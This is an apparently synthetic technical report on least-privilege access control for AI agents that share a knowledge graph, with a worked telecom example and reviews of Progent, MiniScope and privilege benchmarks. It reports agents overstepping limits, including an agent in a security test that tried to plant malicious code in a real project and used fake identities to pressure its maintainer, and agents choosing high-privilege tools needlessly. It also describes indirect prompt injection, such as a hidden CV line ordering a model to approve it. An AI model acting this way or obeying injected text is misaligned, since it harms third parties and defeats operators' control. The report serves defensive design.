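# Least-privilege access control for AI agents that share a knowledge base

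## Agents, shared knowledge bases and the basic terms of access control

Access control determines which people and programs may read or change which data. Least privilege, one of its oldest principles, means that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Engineers worked out much of the theory of access control for the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s, on which many people ran programs and kept files. The same problem has returned with AI agents, because organisations now let several agents share a knowledge base, where one agent reads what another writes. If every agent has full access to the knowledge base, an attacker who takes control of any one of them can read and change everything in it.

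### Agents and the stores they share

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025) uses the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This is broad enough to include a thermostat. Recent security research usually uses a narrower definition. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes agents as AI models that call tools in a loop on behalf of a user, who states the task in ordinary language. A tool is any outside function the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a command that saves a file.

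An agent in this sense is a program that chooses its own steps to reach a goal, which can include querying data, changing it or calling tools. Today's agents are usually built around a language model. Their ability to choose matters for access control because an agent composes its queries as it works, so nobody has the full list beforehand. In a conventional program, the programmer writes the queries in advance, and a reviewer can read the code to see which data it will touch.

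A shared knowledge base can take several forms. A relational database keeps facts in tables of rows and columns. A document index holds passages of text, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A shared agent memory has less structure. Agents write notes during one task, and they or other agents retrieve the notes in a later one. A knowledge graph is a network of facts, each linking two things by a named relationship.

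An access rule protects a different unit in each form (a row or column, a passage, a note, a single fact). The knowledge graph is the easiest to reason about exactly, because every fact in it is a triple, with a subject, a predicate and an object. In the triple `cell2 throughput 120`, the subject is `cell2`, the predicate is `throughput` and the object is `120`. The predicate names the relationship, so a rule about a predicate covers every fact of that kind.

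### A worked example

In this invented example, a mobile network operator serves two business customers, its tenants. It records an "intent" for each, which states what the customer should get from the network but not how to achieve it. The operator's store holds ten triples, with throughput in megabits per second.

| Subject | Predicate | Object | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell1 | throughput | 310 | Radio cell 1 now delivers 310 |
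| cell2 | throughput | 120 | Radio cell 2 now delivers 120 |
| intentA | target | 300 | The goal under intent A is 300 |
| intentA | coversCell | cell1 | Intent A concerns cell 1 |
| intentB | coversCell | cell2 | Intent B concerns cell 2 |
| intentA | ownedBy | tenant1 | Intent A belongs to tenant 1 |
| intentB | ownedBy | tenant2 | Intent B belongs to tenant 2 |
| action9 | proposedFor | intentB | Action 9 is a proposed remedy for intent B |
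| action9 | predictedThroughput | 340 | Action 9 should bring throughput to 340 |
| action9 | status | approved | Action 9 may go ahead |

Cell 1 is above its target. Cell 2 is slow, and action 9 is meant to fix it. The store holds no target for intent B, so the ten triples do not show how the approval was decided, and the example does not specify the rule for deciding it.

Five agents use the store. Their roles come from Abdelrazek and colleagues at Ericsson, whose scheme checks each query against a stored profile of the agent that sent it. The last column shows how many of the ten triples each agent can read.

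| Agent | Task | Reads | Writes | Readable triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Measures the network and updates the store | coversCell | throughput | 2 |
| Proposal | Suggests actions when the network falls short | throughput, target, coversCell | proposedFor | 5 |
| Prediction | Estimates the effect of each action | proposedFor, throughput | predictedThroughput | 3 |
| Evaluation | Judges the actions | predictedThroughput, target, proposedFor | status | 3 |
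| Actuation | Carries out approved actions | status, proposedFor | Nothing in the store; it changes the network | 2 |

No agent reads `ownedBy`, and none writes `target`, `coversCell` or `ownedBy`. The operator's staff maintain those facts.

Without the table, each agent could read all ten triples. The architecture that Abdelrazek and colleagues set out to change is similar. Its agents have full access to the knowledge base because a single vendor is assumed to supply them all. Abdelrazek and colleagues expect operators to mix agents from several vendors in future, which would make open access much harder to justify.

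Agents put questions to a knowledge graph in a query language. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), a working draft from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines the usual one. A SPARQL query looks like a triple with gaps in it, and a question mark shows where a gap is:

`SELECT ?t WHERE { :cell2 :throughput ?t }`

The colons mark names from the operator's own vocabulary, and `?t` is a variable for the database to fill. The database finds one triple that fits the pattern and returns 120. A query can also chain patterns. For example, `SELECT ?t WHERE { :intentB :coversCell ?c . ?c :throughput ?t }` first finds the cell that intent B covers and then that cell's throughput. The answer is again 120, but this query uses two predicates, so the agent that sends it needs permission to read both. The proposal agent has that permission and the prediction agent does not.

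W3C also permits a variable in the predicate position. An agent that knows only the name `action9` can query `:action9 ?p ?o` and get all three facts about it, along with the names of the relationships. A single line with variables in all three positions returns the entire store.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) supplied much of the vocabulary still used in access control. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and which it can therefore hold accountable. In 1975 a principal usually represented a person at a terminal; in this report it can be a user, an agent or a service. Authentication verifies a principal's identity. Authorization gives that principal access to certain information.

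A request can be authenticated without being authorized. A valid certificate can prove that a request comes from the prediction agent, but the table does not allow that agent to read `target`. Authentication also does not show that the agent is still working for its owner, because an agent under an attacker's control presents the same certificate as before.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish several terms that people often use interchangeably. A permission is a rule that allows one specific operation, such as "evaluation may write `status`". Authority is the full scope of what a principal can access and bring about. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation by a user or a designated reviewer that a sensitive step may go ahead. The triple `action9 status approved`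 is not an approval by that definition, since the evaluation agent wrote it and no reviewer had to confirm anything.

An agent's authority can also be much larger than its list of permissions. The evaluation agent is allowed to write one predicate and has no permission to touch the network. But the actuation agent carries out any change marked as approved in the store, so the evaluation agent can change the network by writing that approval. Conversely, Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include authority to send it to someone else.

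The policy decision point determines whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out that decision. When the prediction agent sends the two-pattern query above, the enforcement point holds the query and sends the agent's identity and the two predicates to the decision point. The decision point finds a permission for `throughput` but none for `coversCell`, so it returns a refusal, and the enforcement point blocks the query. An agent that can reach the database without going through the enforcement point avoids this check.

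A decision point needs some general method for deriving its answers, and three are in wide use.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and gives each agent a role. For example, every agent with the grounding role can read `coversCell`. These permissions tend to be coarse. Abdelrazek and colleagues observe that "grounding" may cover user devices, network topology and power consumption, so an agent that measures only one of these receives permissions for all three.

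Attribute-based access control tests properties of the agent, the data and the circumstances at the time of the request. A rule might let a proposal agent read a target only while the operator has assigned that agent to the relevant intent.

Relationship-based access control derives permissions from links between things. Tenant 2 owns intent B, which covers cell 2, so a rule could let tenant 2's agents read the throughput of cell 2 but not that of cell 1.

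A system can combine all three. They are ways of expressing a policy, so an administrator can use any of them to write a very permissive one.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles that bear on how much access a policy should grant. One of them, least privilege, says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason was to limit damage, since an error or accident can then affect only what the program could access. They also wanted to make auditing easier, because if someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it. In the example, a wrong value for `status` points to the evaluation agent or the operator's staff, because no other agent can write that predicate.

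The smallest sufficient set of permissions is hard to judge. The prediction agent can see that action 9 is for intent B, and it can see the throughput of both cells, but it cannot look up which cell intent B covers. Unless each request includes that fact, the agent needs permission to read one more predicate.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the operator withdraws a permission at noon but the decision point still reuses an approval from that morning, the withdrawal has no effect. Zero trust, a design that decides access afresh for each session or request wherever it comes from, has much the same requirement.

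Another two of the eight principles bear directly on a shared store. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in the rules then tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed. The principle of least common mechanism is to minimise what users share, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. A common knowledge base is meant to be such a path, so its designers cannot follow the principle in full. They can only decide what information it may carry and who may add it.

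Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of the principles as a warning sign and a reason to review that part of the design carefully. They did not regard the principles as absolute rules.

### The confused deputy

A system can check every request correctly and still allow an action it should have prevented. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, which took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had a licence to write in SYSX, because it logged usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed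 that the compiler had a valid licence for SYSX and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. The user could not have written to the billing file directly, but the compiler could, and it acted as the user's deputy, so the write went through without any single check failing.

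Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and permit the holder to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not have passed one on.

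The actuation agent in the example is a deputy of the same kind. Only it can change the network, and it does so based on triples that other agents wrote. If a false `action9 status approved` triple enters the store, the actuation agent reads it and performs the action. Its permissions allow it to read that predicate and perform that operation, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

### Prompt injection

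Language models make deputies easier to confuse. Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to treat text it should only process as an instruction to follow. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in a document, message or record that an agent will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

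The title refers to a much older attack, in which a hostile entry in a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved documents as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem the way good practice eliminated the older attack.

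Telling models to ignore instructions in retrieved text would not be enough either. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents often need to take direction from what they read. Tool documentation, for instance, comes from outside and is meant to change an agent's behaviour. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have little reliable information about the source.

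Measured success rates for indirect prompt injection vary considerably. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of 2025. Of these attempts, 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark with 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, also found the threat broad and consistent, and found that greater capability alone did not make a model more robust.

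The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful because they depend on how success is scored. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-scored one set of recorded runs and found a success rate of 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted, but 1.2% when the scorer also checked what the agent had asked the tool to do. One model's rate fell from a reported 62.8% to zero. It had reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and declined to follow it every time. This is only limited evidence of safety, because a model with a true rate of 0.5%, the lowest in the competition, would still have about an 80% chance of showing no successes in 43 attempts.

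A designer should therefore assume that some injected text will get through, and ask what it could then do. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and recommends limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. The ten triples leave little room for planted text, since their values are numbers and short codes. But suppose the grounding agent also reads free-text fault reports from an equipment vendor, and injected text in one of them takes control of the agent. With the permissions in the table, the agent can read two `coversCell` triples and write false throughput figures, but it cannot mark any action as approved, as it could with open access to the store.

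## What least privilege means for an agent that plans its own steps

The principle of least privilege assumes that someone can work out which permissions a task requires. That is hard when an agent chooses its own steps, because two plans for the same goal may need quite different permissions. "Only what the task needs" therefore has no definite meaning until someone has chosen a plan.

### One task, three plans

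Suppose the prediction agent has to estimate the effect of action 9. It needs the current throughput of the cell concerned, and it could get that figure in at least three ways.

| Plan | Predicates the agent must read | Stored facts it sees | Within its current permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the whole store and search it | All seven | 10 | No |
| Look up the action's intent, then the intent's cell, then the cell's throughput | proposedFor, coversCell, throughput | 3 | No, it lacks coversCell |
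| Receive the name of the cell with the request and read its throughput | throughput | 1 | Yes |

All three plans arrive at 120, and all three end with the agent writing `predictedThroughput`.

Zhou and Zhang turn this choice into a condition. Let Π(g, q) be the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π needs, and let G be the permissions the agent holds under its current grant. The agent should look for

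π in Π(g, q) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Here G consists of reading `proposedFor` and `throughput` and writing `predictedThroughput`, so only the third plan qualifies.

A perfect permission minimiser would take any plan and return the smallest set of permissions needed to carry it out. Given the first plan, it would correctly return read access to all seven predicates, because the download would be incomplete if any one were missing. The agent would still have six more read permissions than the third plan uses. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that can prepare a report either by processing approved records locally or by sending a broader dataset to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the plan that uses the outside service may be necessary for that plan, but the task can be done without the extra ones.

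If no adequate plan fits within G, Zhou and Zhang would have the system propose a limited change to the grant, negotiate a reduced result, or ask the user for clarification.

Their condition is weaker than requiring the smallest possible access. If G covered the whole store, all three plans would pass. Zhou and Zhang therefore add that the choice among passing plans should consider how much each one reads and discloses, its cost, and the effort it demands of the user. There may be no best plan, for instance when one reads sensitive records locally and another sends less sensitive ones to a different company. The agent also usually draws up the candidate plans, so an attacker who controls it can leave out those that read and disclose less. Something outside the model still has to enforce G.

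### Capability, permission, need and intention

"What the agent is allowed to do" can mean four different things. Its capability is whatever its tools and connections make technically possible. Its permissions are what the rules allow. Its needs are what an adequate plan requires. The intention is what the person who set the task meant to authorise.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorised.

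A test in July 2026 showed how far agents can go beyond what their operators intend. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. They gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model in 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

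No agent broke out of its isolated test machine. The connection that let an agent download a tool also let it write to strangers, and AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service, but those terms did not technically prevent them. AISI intended the agents to attack a simulated network, and the task needed only a narrow kind of download.

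AISI's account also shows that an agent can misjudge its own needs. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the overstepping, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI does not know how far the agents understood that their targets were real, and the conditions were unusually permissive, so the figures do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI has since decided to require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is building finer network controls.

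### Progent: rules on calls and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restricts what an agent can do when it calls a tool. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. In the worked example, a rule could allow calls to a fact-reading tool only when the requested predicate is `throughput` or `proposedFor`.

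A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. As the agent works, the model can propose changes. An SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. If it would, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise, it is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. For example, restricting the prediction agent to facts about `cell2` would be a narrowing, and adding `coversCell` would be an expansion.

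Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, even if injected text has manipulated the model that proposes the changes. But the first policy determines how large that set is to begin with. If the model writes that policy to fit the plan to download the whole store, the solver will enforce a policy that allows too much access.

In the May 2026 revision of the paper, Shi and colleagues report testing Progent on two prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and plants hostile instructions in some of the text that the tools return. ASB has ten other scenarios. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and 1.0% against the agent with Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o both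 to run the agent and to generate the policies, and the system approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user.

Shi and colleagues also varied the approval setting on AgentDojo. With the first policy frozen, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Automatically refusing every expansion of the policy did slightly better than automatically approving it. Human review brought the rate to zero, but that test assumed an idealised reviewer who would reject unrestricted money transfers and any malicious address.

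Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's legitimate permissions. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their tests, both of which steered the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. Progent would also not stop a compromised grounding agent from writing false throughput figures, because writing throughput is that agent's job. In a system with one coordinating agent and six specialists, Progent blocked more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, a single policy covered all seven agents, so the test did not show whether separate limits for each agent would contain an attack.

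### MiniScope: permissions for a proposed plan

MiniScope, which Jinhao Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, uses an agent's plan to work out which OAuth scopes to request. Scopes are the named bundles of permissions that online services attach to access tokens. One scope might allow a program to read mail, and a broader one to read, send and delete it. MiniScope reconstructs which scopes contain which others, then uses an integer program to assign each scope a 1 (grant it) or a 0 (withhold it) and find the least permissive combination that covers every planned call. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, MiniScope also keeps the reusable credentials away from the agent and passes on its requests during a session.

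The lowest-weight combination depends on the weights someone has assigned, and there may be more than one. Suppose the operator offered access to its store in two bundles, one covering `throughput` and `coversCell` and the other `throughput` and `target`. An agent that needs only `throughput` could use either. Neither bundle contains the other, so containment doesn't determine which grants less privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's design does not specify whether its optimum is unique.

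MiniScope is also the clearest example of the minimiser that Zhou and Zhang describe. It fits permissions to the plan it receives, so it can remove permissions the plan doesn't need but cannot replace an intrusive plan with a less intrusive one.

### Choosing among permitted tools

Limits on permissions don't determine which of the permitted tools an agent will use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured that choice with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones. Any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database and skipping validation checks. The first call to each low-privilege tool returns a temporary error. A run counted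 as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models chose a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 scenarios, or 9.7%. It chose the high-privilege tool at the outset in 5 of these, after one failed tool in 13, and after two in 35, so errors accounted for most of its escalation.

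General safety training did not reliably help. One method cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

Yang and colleagues' measure does not count an agent as over-privileged if it tries each low-privilege tool once and then escalates, even though a second attempt at any of those tools would have worked. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and counted these delayed escalations separately. They also tested two simple remedies: a label on each tool giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10, and an instruction to follow least privilege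 and retry at the same level. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which gained most from the remedies, were as follows.

| Condition | Escalated before trying every low-privilege tool | Used a high-privilege tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

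Labels alone halved premature escalation, but mostly by changing the order in which the agent tried its tools. On five of the eight models, fewer than a third of runs finished without a high-privilege tool, even in the best condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever escalated, but without any remedy it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually stopped and reported the problem after three errors.

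The rates for individual models are rough. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9%. Both teams used simulated tools, and developers have since released newer models. Whatever the exact rates, an agent cannot escalate to a tool it does not have, so the operator should leave a powerful tool out of the grant if a low-privilege one is sufficient.

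### Exploration and approval fatigue

An agent often has to explore before it knows which plan will work, and a narrow grant can stop it from finding out. If it must ask for more access each time it reaches the limit, the user may grow tired of the requests and approve everything.

Zhou and Zhang propose staged grants. The first grant allows limited exploration. The agent uses what it learns to look for a plan that fits its existing permissions, and it asks the user separately for any additional ones. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends a similar approach in which a program starts with minimal scopes and requests more when it needs them.

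Progent's results partly support this reply. Agents completed more tasks when the policy could change than when it was fixed, which confirms that a fixed narrow grant obstructs useful work. Only 6% of the proposed changes expanded permissions, so a reviewer would have had few requests to consider.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people judge what an agent should be allowed to do. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant.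 The third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Group | Excessive actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions approved when prompted | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
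| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so postponed the decision. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

The people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of excessive actions, which does not fit a simple account of approval fatigue, in which more prompts lead to more careless approvals. But the session took only about eleven minutes, so the study did not test what happens after weeks of prompts. Nothing real was at stake either, and Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the standing-rules group to even out the group sizes. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group did significantly worse than the group that decided on every action, but not significantly worse than the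 group with model review.

Progent's attack success rate of zero under ideal human review is therefore a poor forecast for ordinary users. The 1.0% rate with every expansion approved is more informative, at least for attacks like those in AgentDojo, because it does not depend on careful review.

Staged grants look most promising where a fixed rule can settle the request. For example, if the prediction agent discovers that it needs to know which cell intent B covers, the operator could let it read `coversCell` for any intent named in its current request, without an approval prompt. The exploratory stage needs its own limits, because a later refusal cannot take back what the owner has already learned through the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging these mechanisms by false refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks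 they prevent.

### Data an agent may see and data a request requires

A permission usually covers a whole class of data, even though an agent needs only particular items for each request. The prediction agent may read `throughput` for both cells, but it needs only cell 2's figure to estimate action 9. Even a perfect predicate check would let it read both figures. Minimum-necessary disclosure is the rule that a system should release only what the current request requires.

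The same rule applies to what an agent sends, since an agent may have good reason to use a tool and still put too much into the call. If it asks an outside service to forecast the throughput of one cell, the service needs some measurements but probably not the customer's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the arguments of a call and the data it returns as separate levels of least privilege, each with its own limit.

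*ToolMinimize* (2026) presents software that sits between an agent and its tools and rewrites calls to remove sensitive data the task does not need. Its benchmark has 90 scenarios, 60 about tool calls, 15 about messages between agents and 15 about the agent's reasoning. Annotations mark which data each scenario needs. The four "models" in the evaluation are simulated profiles that alter scripted calls in fixed ways. Their results can show whether the software removes unneeded data, but they are weak evidence of how much of it real models share.

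Someone must also decide what is necessary, which again depends on the plan. A forecast based on one cell's recent history needs less data than one that compares the cell with every other cell, but it may be less accurate. So the quality threshold q in Zhou and Zhang's condition affects disclosure as well as permissions.

### Least autonomy

Everything so far concerns one agent's permissions at a time. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this is too narrow, because agents can combine their permissions or approve one another's actions. Least autonomy considers what an agent can access, as least privilege does, but also what the agents it can influence are able to do. Parisel offers it as a complement to ordinary access control, which would still check individual requests.

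The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write a resource that the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly, provided that a score for the pair reaches a threshold θ. The score measures how far apart the relevant resources lie in a tree of the organisation. For two different resources whose closest shared branch is at depth D, the distance is

F × 2^−(2D+1),

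where F runs from 1 to 2 according to the sensitivity of the resources. Two resources that share only the root of the tree (D = 0) are between 0.5 and 1 apart, and two in the same top-level branch (D = 1) are between 0.125 and 0.25 apart. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

This captures a danger that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss, such as the evaluation agent's power over the network through the `status` it writes. But the score can underrate that link. For agents that meet through a shared resource, Parisel takes the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. The evaluation agent writes `status`, and the actuation agent reads `status` and `proposedFor`, all in the same store. If the store and the network equipment are separate top-level branches, the score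 is at most 0.25, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove the arrow. The actuation agent's power over the equipment does not count, because it is a power to change the equipment, not to read it. It would count if the two agents could also message each other directly, since Parisel then compares all of both agents' permissions.

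## Checking every query against the predicates an agent may use

A table of permissions has no effect unless some component checks each query against it. In October 2025, Abdelrazek and colleagues at the network equipment maker Ericsson proposed a scheme for doing this, in which an agent logs in, registers and receives an authorization profile, the stored list of what it may read and write. The following May, *Dynamic Authorization for Knowledge-Base Agents in 6G* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2026) added an algorithm that checks every query against the profile.

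In both versions, a reasoner controls access to the store. A reasoner is a program that applies logical rules to stored facts and derives new ones. Here it is both the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The profiles are triples too, so the operator needs no separate policy system.

### From login to authorization profile

An agent connects to the reasoner over TLS, and each checks the other's certificate. The agent's certificate must include a role, such as `role=grounder`. If authentication fails, the reasoner ends the session and deletes anything it has stored about the agent.

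The agent then registers by giving the reasoner its identity, a callback address, and the predicates and resources it needs, written as triples with the agent as the subject. A blank object in one of these triples counts as a wildcard, because the agent could then monitor any kind of data on any part of the network. A rule checks that every object has an actual value.

From these statements and the agent's role, the reasoner builds the profile. The rule for default permissions is, in simplified form,

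Permission(A, P) ⇐ AgentRole(A, R) ∧ InitialPermission(R, P) ∧ ¬Exceptions(A, R, P)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Agent A receives permission P if it has role R, P is one of that role's default permissions, and no exception applies. An exception could, for instance, narrow the permissions of a grounding agent that measures only one kind of data.

In the worked example, the proposal agent's profile might look like this while it is working on intent A:

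| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | proposalAgent |
| Role | Proposal |
| May read | throughput, target, coversCell |
| May write | proposedFor |
| Intent in scope | intentA |

The reasoner saves each profile as a separate graph in the knowledge base. The vocabulary for describing profiles comes from TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association, and has 26 concepts and 30 relationships.

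### From query to answer

The 2026 version has a single rule for access to a triple with subject s, predicate p and object o:

Auth(A, s, p, o) ← Req(A, p) ∧ Profile(A, p) ∧ Role(A, R)

Agent A may access the triple if it has requested p, its profile contains p, and it has a role R. The algorithm built around this rule works as follows:

1. Extract all the triple patterns from the query.
2. Go through the patterns one by one. If a pattern has a variable as its predicate, refuse the query.
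3. If the predicate has a name, check whether the agent's profile and the security rules allow it. If they do not, log a violation and revoke the session.
4. Once every pattern has passed, run the query.
5. Remove any results that fall outside the agent's current task, and return the rest.

The ban on variable predicates is meant to stop what Abdelrazek and colleagues call "crawling", in which an agent discovers relationships outside its job, for instance by sending `:action9 ?p ?o`. The paper's text exempts agents that work in an administrative scope, but its algorithm does not, so an implementer would have to add the exemption.

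The ban also blocks some harmless queries. The only triple with `cell1` as its subject is `cell1 throughput 310`, which the proposal agent may read, yet the algorithm would refuse `:cell1 ?p ?o`. The W3C's SPARQL standard lets a query list the values a variable can take, so an agent could limit `?p` to `throughput` and `target`, but the algorithm would refuse that query too. These refusals cause little trouble if the operator tells each agent which predicates it may use, because the agent can then name them in its queries.

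Hiding predicate names is unlikely to protect much by itself, because Abdelrazek and colleagues want standards bodies to agree on one authorization vocabulary, and vendors that build compatible agents will need to know the other names too. The ban is more useful for ensuring that the reasoner can identify which predicates a query will use before running it.

### The proposal agent asks about every cell

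Suppose the proposal agent, while working on intent A, sends this query:

`SELECT ?c ?t WHERE { ?i :coversCell ?c . ?c :throughput ?t }`

The query retrieves every cell that any intent covers, and its throughput. The reasoner extracts two patterns, one with the predicate `coversCell` and one with `throughput`. Both predicates are in the profile, so the query runs and returns two rows.

| ?c | ?t |
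|---|---|
| cell1 | 310 |
| cell2 | 120 |

Intent B, which belongs to tenant 2, covers cell 2, but the predicate check does not take this into account. Only the fifth and final step compares the rows with the agent's scope, removes cell 2 and returns the figure for cell 1. If an operator built only the first four steps, an agent working for tenant 1 could read tenant 2's network performance.

Now suppose the same agent asks whether action 9 has been approved:

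`SELECT ?s WHERE { :action9 :status ?s }`

The profile does not contain `status`, so the reasoner logs a violation and revokes the session without running the query. Adding the `status` pattern to the earlier query about cells would have the same effect, because every pattern has to pass.

This is a severe penalty for an agent that composes its queries as it works. The prediction agent, for example, would lose its session for trying to look up which cell intent B covers, even if nobody had attacked it. A query with a variable predicate is only refused. If a query contains both faults, the outcome depends on which pattern comes first, because the algorithm stops at the first failure.

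### Why the scheme rejects permission inheritance

Permission inheritance means an agent automatically gains a permission through a role, a group or another permission. The broad grounding role is one example.

Abdelrazek and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work on access control for graphs dealt with social networks, where the main difficulty was managing a growing number of users. Inheritance helps with this. *RelBAC* (Giunchiglia, Zhang and Crispo, 2008) models a permission as a relation between users and objects, and arranges users, objects and permissions in hierarchies. In its notation, `Coder ⊑ KnowDive` means that every coder belongs to the KnowDive research group, so coders get the group's access. `Write ⊑ Read` means that anyone who can write an object can also read it. An administrator can give a new coder all the usual permissions by adding one fact.

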